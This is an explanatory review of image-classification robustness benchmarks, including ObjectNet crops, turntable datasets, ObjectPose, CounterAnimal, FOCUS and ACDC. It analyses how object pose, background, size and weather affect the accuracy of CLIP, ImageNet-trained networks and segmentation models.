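In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji objected that the original ObjectNet test gave the networks whole scenes. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, so networks trained on them get little training in picking out one object among many. Borji drew a box around the target object in each of the 18,574 photographs and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

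He didn't have the original code, so he ran both the whole photographs and the crops through his own. Cropping raised the accuracy of all six networks by 20 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. However, his scores for whole photographs were lower than the original ones, perhaps because he didn't average each network's predictions over several altered copies of each picture. His scores for the crops were only 10 to 15 points higher than the original scores for whole photographs.

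By the smaller estimate, cropping recovers about a quarter to a third of the 40 to 45 points lost, and by the larger one at least half. Borji reckons that even adding 30 points to the best original scores would leave them at least 15 points below ImageNet scores, and concludes that ObjectNet is still much harder.

Cropping removes other objects, cuts out most of the assigned room, and makes the target larger, all at the same time. Networks like these usually shrink every picture to about 224 pixels on each side, so a remote control that fills a tenth of the photograph's width is only about 22 pixels wide when the network receives it, whereas after cropping it fills the frame.

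Borji's explanation stresses clutter. In an earlier version, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), he wrote more cautiously that ObjectNet's photographs appear more cluttered, but that he hadn't measured this because the dataset has no labels for the other objects. Barbu and colleagues describe ObjectNet's objects as centred and rarely covered, and many of its backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, though they acknowledge that they didn't tell workers where in a room to put an object or how tidy the place should be.

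Borji also ran a small experiment on 1,000 pictures from COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that OOD-CV-v2 used for its cut-outs. He trained one network on whole pictures, one on crops and one on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each on the same kind of picture it was trained on. They scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3% respectively. Unfamiliarity with the kind of picture therefore doesn't fully explain the 11-point advantage of crops over whole pictures. The 2-point advantage of cut-outs over crops was measured on 300 test pictures and could easily be chance.

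This experiment doesn't separate clutter from size either, because the objects' boxes covered only about a third of each picture on average. Greying out everything outside the box without enlarging the object could separate them. Accuracy would jump if clutter and surroundings were the problem and barely change if size was.

Borji's later tests of detectors help somewhat here, because detectors are built to find small objects in busy scenes and should cope with both problems. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) ran two detectors trained on COCO, EfficientDet and DetectoRS, on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes that also occur in COCO. The tests measured average precision, which is stricter than mAP@50 because it also rewards tightly fitting boxes. EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS scored 49.1 and 20.3.

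Object size could still be a problem for classifiers on ObjectNet, even though nearly all its objects were large by COCO's definition. COCO counts an object as large if it covers more than 96 by 96 pixels in the original picture. An object 100 pixels wide in a photograph 720 pixels across can count as large, but scaling the photograph to 224 pixels for a classifier shrinks the object to about 31.

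The detectors' losses are probably exaggerated too. Borji drew one box per photograph, and when several objects of the same class stood close together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. A detector that correctly finds four chairs would draw four boxes and normally lose marks for all of them. Even so, both detectors lost more than 27 points, and clutter probably doesn't explain all of that loss.

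### Hands, labels and other things that come with a pose

While drawing the boxes, Borji noticed other reasons for mistakes. Some labels were wrong, some objects were hard to make out in dim light, and a pet food container was recognisable only from the writing on it. Several classes are easily confused, such as "bath towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". Barbu and colleagues had told the people who checked the photographs to be permissive, to avoid removing difficult ones, and this probably let some bad labels through.

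Borji also found many photographs in which a hand covers part of the object. A mug won't stay tilted at 45 degrees unless someone holds it or props it up, and the team let workers decide how. Photographs of unusual rotations are therefore likely to include more hands, which makes occlusion a confound for pose. Hands don't always make recognition harder, though. The safety pin was the easiest class for almost every network, and its photographs typically show a single pin held up by a person at about the same distance from the camera.

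ObjectNet is therefore a good test of whether a network can recognise household objects in real homes, but a weak measure of how much pose alone lowers accuracy.

### Toys on a turntable

Researchers can hold far more of the picture constant in a laboratory. iLab-20M, which Borji, Izadi and Itti published in 2016, contains photographs of 718 toy vehicles of 15 kinds, including boats, tanks, vans and UFOs. Each toy sat on a turntable under a semicircular arc of 11 cameras, and eight turntable positions gave 88 views of it. The team repeated the views under five lighting conditions and with three focus settings, which makes 88 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 pictures of each toy against each background. They photographed each toy against 14 to 40 printed scenes, and the full set has about 20 million pictures.

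Turntable photographs can show the same toy from different angles with the same lighting, focus and background, so that only the pose differs. ObjectNet has no such matched pairs, so a low score on tilted mugs may be due to the particular mugs that workers happened to tilt rather than the tilt itself.

Using toys makes the photographs less realistic. A toy bus has simplified details and sits in front of a printed scene with no other traffic. All the objects are vehicles. Because the toys always stand upright and the cameras, on an arc above a table, can't photograph the underside, none of the 88 views shows a bus on its roof. The 20 million pictures show 718 toys from many angles, but they capture little of the variety among buses.

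Toybox, a set of videos in which people turn hand-held objects, falls between laboratory and home photography in how controlled it is. Each video shows one object from a continuous range of angles, including from below, which a turntable can't show. But the hand covers part of the object and moves with it, so the hand's appearance changes along with the object's pose.

*OOWL500* (2021) used drones to photograph each object from a planned set of positions. It argues for returning to the laboratory because photographers rarely upload pictures with poor lighting, odd angles or motion blur, so web searches cannot collect them evenly. Drones are cheap and easy to program, and they can photograph real objects, including ones too large for a turntable. As with iLab-20M, the object stays the same while the angle changes. But someone still has to bring each object to the drones, which limits the number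 of objects, and a hovering drone probably holds its position less exactly than a camera bolted to an arc.

### Class and viewpoint pairs missing from training

Turntable sets allow an experiment that is impossible with web photographs, because the photographer controls each object's pose. Researchers can train a network on buses photographed only from the front and tanks photographed only from the side, then test whether it recognises a bus from the side.

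Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, used a two-million-picture subset of iLab-20M to test whether networks can recognize objects in combinations of class and viewpoint that were missing from training. They used six kinds of vehicle and six directions around the turntable, giving a grid of 36 class and viewpoint pairs. They held out six pairs for testing, one from each row and column, so that every class and every viewpoint still appeared in training, but never in those combinations. They trained networks on varying numbers of the other pairs and kept the total number of training pictures fixed, so a network trained on more pairs had fewer pictures of each.

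The networks had to name both the class and the viewpoint, and their score was the square root of the product of the two accuracies. Networks trained on more class-viewpoint pairs did much better on the six pairs missing from training. They did a little worse on new pictures of pairs they had trained on, because the same number of training pictures covered more variety. Accuracy on class alone didn't always rise steadily, which the team attributes to the random choice of pairs.

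Madan and colleagues also found that two separate networks, one for naming the class and one for naming the viewpoint, did far better on the class-viewpoint pairs missing from the training set than one network trained for both. Engineers commonly use a shared network because the two tasks are often thought to help each other, and it was marginally better on pairs in the training set. Doubling its width didn't close the gap on the missing pairs, so the separate networks' advantage didn't come just from having more units.

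The team's explanation concerns single units in the network's last convolutional layer. A unit is useful for recognising buses if it responds strongly to buses, weakly to everything else, and equally from every side. They scaled each unit's activity to between 0 and 1 and defined two scores:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and b is its average for the other classes. The highest and lowest values are its activity for that top class across viewpoints. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance. For example, a unit that averages 0.8 for buses and 0.2 for other vehicles has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for buses ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is √0.48, or about 0.69. The team used the same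 method to score units that respond to particular viewpoints, swapping class and viewpoint.

Specialisation and accuracy on the missing pairs both rose as training included more pairs, and both were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. This correlation doesn't prove that specialised units cause the better accuracy, but the explanation makes sense, because a shared network has to preserve viewpoint information that a class-only network can discard.

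A network doesn't need training pictures of every object from every side, provided that it has been trained on enough variety across objects. This is one reason to expect a web-trained model to recognise some poses that it has rarely encountered for a given class. The effect may be weaker for other objects and poses, though. Toy buses, cars and tanks have similar fronts, sides and wheels, so what a network learns about one helps with the others. Training on teapots would help much less with bicycles. The viewpoints missing from training were also ordinary ones, with the toy standing upright.

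### Upside-down objects, rendered and real

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, studied poses such as an overturned fire engine. Their main test set, ObjectPose, consists of computer-generated images. They took 3D models of 17 objects, rotated each about three axes in steps of two degrees, and placed it in front of two matching scenes and a plain grey background. Only the angle changes within a series, a level of control that photographs of a real fire engine could not match. They kept only 3D models that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time in near-upright positions, so that failures in other positions could be attributed to the pose.

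The 38 networks Abbas and Deny tested lost between 14.5 and 45.5 points of accuracy on unusual poses, with an average loss of 29.5. Accuracy was lowest when objects were turned 90 degrees. Network design made little difference, nor did training with or without labels. A very large training set did help. The best network was the largest version of Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images and then adjusted to ImageNet's classes. Yet SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did no better. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and skewed copies of its images, while SWAG's used only cropping and flipping.

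CLIP didn't do well on this test despite training on 400 million images. It was the only network with a very large training set whose makers hadn't also trained it on ImageNet's labels, so its weakness may come partly from trouble naming the classes, as with its ordinary ImageNet score. Describing the pose in the text, as in "an upside-down forklift", helped only slightly.

The experiment also shows why an object's pose is hard to separate from its surroundings, even with perfect control. Turning a fire engine over on an ordinary street changes its pose, but also makes it a strange thing to find there. Abbas and Deny compared images in which only the object had turned with images in which the background had turned with it. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright. The best networks did better when it turned with the object, and they also improved when grey replaced the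 natural scenes. Abbas and Deny conclude that weaker networks use an upright background as a clue, while the best ones are hindered by an object that doesn't fit the scene.

They then turned the objects about all three axes and also reduced their size, using only grey backgrounds. The networks scored 24.5 to 78.2 points below their accuracy on upright objects. For most networks, accuracy with both changes was close to the accuracy on turned objects multiplied by the accuracy on shrunken ones, as it would be if the two changes caused failures independently.

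OOD-CV's ResNet-50 fell short of such a product when pose and context were both unusual. Pose and context may interfere with each other in a way that pose and size do not, which the experiment with turned backgrounds makes plausible. The shortfall may instead come from unlabelled differences between OOD-CV's photographs, since such differences can't occur in generated images on a grey background.

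To test the networks on real pictures, Abbas and Deny used frames from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that workers made by walking around everyday objects. They sampled about 1,000 frames from each of ten ImageNet classes. For comparison, they used photographs of the same classes from ImageNetV2, a later test set built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. On average, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on CO3D than on ImageNetV2. Four networks with very large training sets, two of them versions of CLIP, did almost equally well on both.

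The 5.2-point loss on CO3D frames is small compared with the 29.5-point loss on generated images. Abbas and Deny suggest that people walking around an object don't reach the strangest views. A bench in the CO3D videos, for example, normally stands on its legs. The same networks lost more, 10.4 points, between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, another set of ordinary photographs, which was not designed to change the pose. CO3D frames also differ from web photographs in camera, framing and setting, so the 5.2 points may not all be due to the viewpoint.

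It is harder to say how much of the remaining loss in accuracy people would share. Abbas and Deny looked through the best network's mistakes and found some that anyone would make, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when a hammerhead's head is out of sight. Others seemed specific to networks, such as mistaking a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp, or a bicycle for a unicycle. They judged the mistakes by eye and planned a proper comparison with people. Earlier experiments suggest that such a comparison should record time as well as accuracy, because people take longer to name an everyday object the further it is turned from upright. Most image classifiers, by contrast, do the same amount of computation for every picture.

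## CounterAnimal and FOCUS: familiar objects in usual and unusual settings

ObjectNet's team could ask people to put household objects in unusual places, but researchers can't do this with wild animals. To test how much networks depend on an object's surroundings outdoors, they have to find photographs taken in different places and sort them. CounterAnimal and FOCUS were both built this way. In CounterAnimal, CLIP models typically lose more accuracy in unusual settings than networks trained on ImageNet, while in FOCUS, CLIP loses the least. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team decided which settings were unusual.

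### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that existing tests overstated CLIP's robustness. Researchers had designed most of those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks, and a model trained on web images may have different weaknesses.

The team took the names of ImageNet animals and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist. They deleted photographs with wrong labels and those in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. They then labeled the rest by background, using 14 labels such as snow, grass, sky, road and human (for an animal on someone's hand), and left out photographs that were hard to assign. Some labels overlap, such as "earth" and "ground".

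In the last step, a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) classified every photograph zero-shot, choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The team kept only the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

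For polar bears, the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. The CLIP model labelled 97.6% of the bears on snow correctly and 70.9% of those on grass, a drop of 26.7 points. (For CounterAnimal, the drop is the easy accuracy minus the hard accuracy.)

The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the groups "common" and "counter". "Easy" and "hard" would be more accurate, because the team chose the groups by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often each animal appears in each place.

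### Drops for CLIP, ImageNet networks and chatbots

Wang and colleagues tested 28 CLIP models and 15 networks trained on ImageNet, and all 43 did worse on the hard group. The table shows a selection of them, with accuracy averaged over the 45 animals. LAION-2B is a larger dataset related to LAION-400M, and DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are web collections strictly filtered for quality.

| Training pictures | Network | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
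|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (CLIP) | ViT-B/32, which chose the groups | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| OpenAI's 400 million (CLIP) | ViT-B/32 | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-B/32 | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| LAION-400M (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| DataComp-1B (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
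| DFN-5B (CLIP) | ViT-H/14, larger input pictures | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt, large | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Training the ViT-L/14 on more web pictures, with LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, lowered its drop by only 1.6 points. Larger networks and filtered training pictures helped much more, and the DFN-5B model had a smaller drop than any of the ImageNet networks. CLIP therefore does worse on CounterAnimal than ImageNet networks of the same design, but not when the best models of each kind are compared.

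The team also tested MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, two chatbots that pass the output of a CLIP-type image network to a language model. To save computation, the chatbots chose among only 20 easily confused names for each animal. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA's from 40.1% to 30.1%. On the same 20 names, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost more points, falling 14.3 from a starting accuracy of 86.4%, but LLaVA lost a larger share of its accuracy, a quarter compared with a sixth. Both chatbots are several generations behind today's, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

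### Why CLIP might learn the background

If most pictures captioned "polar bear" show snow, the snow helps CLIP match picture and caption, and the training objective doesn't discourage CLIP from using it. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model in which each picture has two features, one for the animal and one for the background, that agree in nearly all training pictures. A simple version of CLIP trained on these pictures is accurate when animal and background agree but often wrong when they don't. The proof requires the background to give a stronger signal than the animal, which may be true of a small bird in a wide sky but probably not of a bear that fills the frame.

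A further experiment used nine classes of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. CLIP models were trained further on these pictures, either with CLIP's own objective or as ordinary classifiers. CLIP's objective gave no meaningful extra robustness over ordinary classifier training when colours and classes no longer matched.

The proof and the experiment explain why backgrounds can mislead CLIP, but not why ImageNet networks do better on CounterAnimal, since ordinary classifiers learned the same shortcuts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pictures, because animals tend to appear against different backgrounds in web collections than in ImageNet.

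They checked this with a search tool for LAION-5B, a still larger web collection, by counting the backgrounds in the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name. Of the 100 polar bear pictures, 17 showed the bear on snow and 1 on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, and the hard background for seven, including the arctic fox. These pictures aren't a random sample, but the count supports the idea that CLIP does best where it has had the most training examples.

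### Groups chosen by CLIP's own mistakes

Choosing the groups by one model's accuracy can make that model look worse than it is, because the lowest scores picked for the hard group are partly due to chance. Barbu and colleagues' ranking of ObjectNet's rooms has the same problem.

The drop is 30.2 points for the ViT-B/32 used to choose the groups and 22 to 24 points for three other CLIP models of the same design, so roughly 6 to 8 points of the first model's drop probably come from the selection. Wang and colleagues had chosen the groups using a single wording of the text that CLIP matches to each picture. When they repeated the test with OpenAI's 80 wordings, the first model's drop fell to 23.5 points, and they concluded that the selection had fitted the wording more than the particular model.

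Individual animals show the effect clearly. The model that chose the groups scored 84% on beavers in water and 67% on beavers on grass. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same pictures scored 76% and 85%, so for that model the "hard" background was the easy one. Even the polar bears are a less impressive example with another model, because OpenAI's ViT-B/32 got all the bears on snow right and 93.6% of those on grass. (The paper prints this drop as 16.36 points, but the difference is 6.36.)

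Chance doesn't explain the accuracy drops of models that weren't used to select the data. But those models may share real weaknesses with the model that was used, and CLIP models are more likely to share them than ImageNet networks are. ImageNet-A is biased in the same way against networks that resemble the ResNet-50 used to filter its images.

Wang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by building a second set, CounterAnimal-I, with the same procedure but using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP. The table gives the average drop in points on both sets, excluding the two models used to choose the groups.

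| Which model chose the groups | 27 CLIP models | 14 ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (CounterAnimal) | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (CounterAnimal-I) | 15.6 | 21.5 |

The comparison reverses. The CLIP models lose about the same amount on both sets, while the ImageNet networks lose almost 8 points more on the set selected using a similar network. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two families learn different shortcuts, and that their procedure can find the shortcuts of either. That seems right, but it also means that neither set can show which family depends more on backgrounds. A fair comparison would need groups selected without using any of the tested models, perhaps based on how often each background appears in the training pictures.

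Different model families share some weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lose in each class when misleading cues, such as a typical background, are missing. The losses of two models correlated at 0.69 across classes on average, so a class where one model loses a lot of accuracy is usually one where others do too.

### Backgrounds and what changes with them

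CounterAnimal's photographs aren't matched pairs, so the animals may differ between the groups. A flamingo in the sky is flying, which changes its pose. A cicada on a human hand is probably close to the camera. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans (a kind of grouse) are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the change from snow to grass also changes their color.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many of CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Their method divides a picture into regions by grouping patches that CLIP represents similarly. It then stops the network from using one region at a time and records how much worse the picture matches the name CLIP chose. The regions that matter most form a heat map. If the map mostly covers the background instead of the animal, they count the mistake as background-driven.

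A CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group to the background. By that count, the background caused mistakes on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for less than 2 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. The model mostly confused similar-looking animals, for example labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

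That conclusion is probably too strong, because a confusion between similar animals can also be due to the background. If the coat isn't enough for CLIP to distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah, open grassland may lead it to predict cheetah, even though the heat map covers the animal. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals.

CounterAnimal includes two similar birds, ptarmigans and prairie chickens, whose easy and hard backgrounds are reversed. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which wasn't used to choose the easy and hard groups, correctly labelled 89% of ptarmigans on snow and 53% on grass. For prairie chickens, it got 61% right on grass and 32% on snow. This suggests that accuracy depends on the combination of bird and background, since snow can't simply make birds harder to recognise if it helps with ptarmigans. Seasonal changes in plumage may explain some of the ptarmigan's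 drop, but prairie chickens stay brown all year.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) builds a harder test from such pairs. It trains a classifier on two similar animals, each photographed against only one kind of background, then tests it on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

Tests that keep the object the same also suggest that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, which places the same birds in front of water and land. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds in front of water and 70.1% in front of land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1% in front of land to 90.5% in front of water. The pictures are composites, but the birds are identical and the pictures were not chosen using a CLIP model, so the drops are good evidence that the background affects CLIP's answers.

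Comparisons of CLIP with other networks are more mixed. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) added noise to parts of pictures and found that models trained by contrasting examples, as CLIP is, depended relatively less on the object itself than other models did. When *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle pictures, a CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 54 points of accuracy, an ordinary ViT-B/32 lost 31, and a ResNet-50 lost 74. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP was better than simple classifiers at separating true members of a class from pictures that shared only a misleading cue, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP's ranking against other networks seems to depend on which cues the researchers test.

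### Swapping or removing the background

Agarwal and colleagues built their own test set, COVAR, which has tighter control but uses edited pictures. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to place the object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editor may also alter the object while changing its surroundings, so the setting may not account for all of the loss.

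They then changed the size, viewpoint and position of the object in the edited pictures, and size mattered most. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scored 62.2% on the edited pictures and 32.6% when the objects were resized, and the share of mistakes attributed to the background rose from 15.7% to 30.2%. Keuper (2025) also found, with synthetic pictures, that an object's size and position affect how much a model relies on the background. CounterAnimal leaves out photographs with small animals, so it may understate how much backgrounds matter in ordinary wildlife pictures.

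COVAR also covers newer models than CounterAnimal did. A ViT-B/16 version of SigLIP2 with large input pictures scored 64.9% across the changed settings, against 52.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 2021. But 20.3% of SigLIP2's mistakes were attributed to the background, compared with 15.6% of the older model's. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives background-driven mistakes on 7.1% of the pictures for SigLIP2 and 7.5% for the older model. SigLIP2's gain therefore came almost entirely from making fewer mistakes of other kinds.

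Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, went further and removed the background. A separate network cuts out each object, and the classifier receives the cut-out enlarged on a grey background. This raised accuracy on all five background tests they tried, including CounterAnimal. Enlarging the object could account for some of the gain, as it could for Borji's crops of ObjectNet. The method also needs a way to choose which object to classify. In one version, the researchers picked the cut-out that best matched the correct label, which would not be available in practice.

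### FOCUS: time of day, weather and place

For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) relied mainly on people rather than a model to decide which settings were unusual. They collected about 37,000 pictures of ten kinds of object (truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird) by searching the web for phrases such as "car in rain" or "bird at night". Each phrase describes only one property of a picture, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled all three.

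- Time of day could be day or night.
- Weather could be sunny, cloudy, partly cloudy, foggy, raining or snowing.
- Place could be any combination of forest, grass, indoors, rocks, sand, street, snow and water.

Workers could also answer "none" for each property. Two workers labelled each picture, and the researchers kept the answers of the worker who did better on two test pictures mixed into the batch. About 21,000 pictures remained.

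FOCUS counts night, rain, snowfall and fog as unusual for every object, but whether a place is unusual depends on the object. The researchers marked pairs that were rare in their collection, such as "ship on grass", as unusual. They added planes on water because ImageNet's two aeroplane classes leave out seaplanes. The paper acknowledges that these choices are subjective. As a check, the researchers ran a statistical test for pictures unlike ImageNet's. Across the different places, it flagged 86% to 93% of planes and 27% to 37% of birds, so the result depended much more on the object than on the setting.

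Every picture in FOCUS has all three labels, so researchers can count how many unusual properties it has. Of the 20,813 pictures, 14,144 have no unusual properties, 5,974 have one, 674 have two and 21 have all three. Eight networks all did worse on pictures with one unusual property than on pictures with none, and worse still on pictures with two.

For each property, the researchers also calculated a gap, which is the accuracy on all pictures where that property is ordinary minus the accuracy on all pictures where it is unusual. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for four of the networks.

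| Network | Night | Rain, snowfall or fog | Unusual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

CLIP had the smallest gap for night and place and tied for the smallest for weather, although EfficientNet-B7 had the highest accuracy. This doesn't contradict CounterAnimal, since FOCUS didn't use CLIP's mistakes to choose its settings. If anything, including planes on water slightly favours CLIP, because the researchers picked that setting for being missing from ImageNet. They also trained classifiers on FOCUS and used them to estimate that ImageNet has very few pictures taken in the dark or in bad weather. Web collections may well have more, which could explain why CLIP lost no accuracy at night.

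FOCUS also avoids the problem of similar animals. Any of ImageNet's dog breeds counts as a correct answer for "dog", so confusing two terriers is not an error. The remaining mistakes often clearly come from the setting. A ResNet-50 labelled a cat in water as a brown bear, and it labelled a picture taken out at sea as "seashore" because it relied on the water.

The gap for each property still partly reflects the other two. Judging by the group sizes, about half of the pictures with unusual weather also have an unusual place, compared with a quarter of the other pictures. If an unusual place lowers CLIP's score by 15 points, this difference explains nearly 4 points of its 17-point weather gap and leaves about 13. The labels allow a cleaner comparison between the 448 pictures in which only the weather is unusual and the 14,144 ordinary ones. The mix of objects also differs between groups.

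For some objects, networks did better at night than by day. Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that rain, snow and fog, which mostly appear in the daytime pictures, lowered the daytime scores. The difference could also be due to chance, because FOCUS has only 45 birds and 56 dogs photographed at night.

Their paper also gives the overall gap between ordinary pictures and pictures with at least one unusual property, which is 21.6 points for CLIP and 29.8 for ResNet. The CLIP gap is too large to fit the separate gaps in the table, given the group sizes, so the researchers may have averaged the two sets of figures differently.

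In a further experiment, they retrained the last layer of each network except CLIP on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. ViT-B/16 gained 40 points on pictures with one unusual property and 56 on pictures with two. The networks had evidently already extracted enough information to recognise many of the objects. However, the training and test pictures came from the same searches, so the gain is larger than it would be on new pictures.

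### NICO++: training in some contexts and testing in others

CounterAnimal and FOCUS test models that are already trained. *NICO++* (2022), from the team behind the NICO contest, also lets researchers control the contexts used in training. All its classes share a set of common contexts, grouped by location (such as indoors), background (such as on grass) and time (such as dim light or winter). Researchers can train a network on objects in some contexts and test it on the same objects in others. Networks generally did better when the test covered one group of contexts than when it covered more. This design suits networks trained from scratch, since a web-trained model's training data probably already included most of these contexts. In the supplement to the conference version of *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal (2026) reports that CLIP scored 88.4% zero-shot on NICO, the earlier collection,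 and did badly on only a few classes. One weak case was cars in water, where its accuracy was around 30%. When CLIP labelled such a car as a ship, the heat map covered the water and the sky.

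## ACDC and ImageNet-ES: retaking a scene in other weather, light or camera settings

ACDC and ImageNet-ES are built from matched pairs of photographs, whereas CounterAnimal, FOCUS and NICO++ compare photographs of different animals and objects. For *ACDC* (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool of ETH Zürich went back to the same streets. For ImageNet-ES, a team at Seoul National University rephotographed pictures on a screen.

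### Driving the same route twice

Networks tested on ACDC perform semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel of a photograph with a class such as road, person or sky. They are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels correctly given its label divided by the number that belong to the class or received its label, and mIoU is the average over 19 classes. If a bicycle covers 100 pixels and a network gives the bicycle label to 100 pixels, 50 of them correctly, the score for bicycles is 50/150, or 33%. These scores therefore look lower than ordinary accuracies.

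The ACDC team drove around Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. They kept only the stretches where the fog, darkness, rain or snow was severe. From these they hand-picked 1,000 pictures each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, with any two pictures from one recording at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. For each condition, 400 pictures are for training, 100 for validation (106 for night) and 500 for testing. The training, validation and test pictures come from separate areas, so no test street appears in the training pictures.

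For every recording in bad conditions, the team drove the same route again in daylight and clear weather, with no snow on the ground. The camera logged its GPS position on both drives. A program then aligned the two full sequences of positions, keeping matched points as close together as possible overall. Matching each point to the nearest one from the other drive can fail where a route loops back on itself, because the nearest point may come from a different pass along the street.

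The two photographs in a pair show the same place from about the same spot. GPS readings can be off by several metres, so the viewpoints may differ slightly. The drives took place at different times, so the cars and pedestrians are different, and trees that are bare in the snow may be in leaf in the clear picture. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so pictures in those three conditions were taken through a pane of glass, possibly wet or reflecting, that is missing from their clear partners.

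The team first used the pairs for labelling. An annotator labelled whatever was recognisable in the bad-weather picture and left the rest blank, then used the clear-weather picture and the original video to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Labelling took 3.3 hours per picture, or about 13,000 hours in total. The clear picture can show where a pavement runs under the snow, but it can't show a car that passed only on the snowy day.

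### Night is the hardest condition

ACDC has a separate score for each weather condition, whereas OOD-CV has one score for all its fog, rain and snow pictures. The table gives mIoU in per cent for three networks. HRNet is a convolutional network that the ACDC team tested in 2021. SegFormer-B5 is a newer transformer, and its scores come from a survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). Rein trains small modules added to a large pretrained network, usually DINOv2, which is kept fixed. Its scores come from *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025). Cityscapes is a standard collection of street photographs taken by day in good weather.

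| Network | Labelled training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet | ACDC, all four conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | Cityscapes | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Rein | Cityscapes and ACDC's clear pictures | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Rein | the same, plus ACDC's four conditions | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 |

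Scores are easier to compare along a row than down a column, because the HRNet scores come from the 500 test pictures per condition and the Rein scores from the 100 or so validation pictures. In every row, night has the lowest score, by 9 to 20 points. Rain is the easiest condition for HRNet, and fog is the easiest for the two newer networks.

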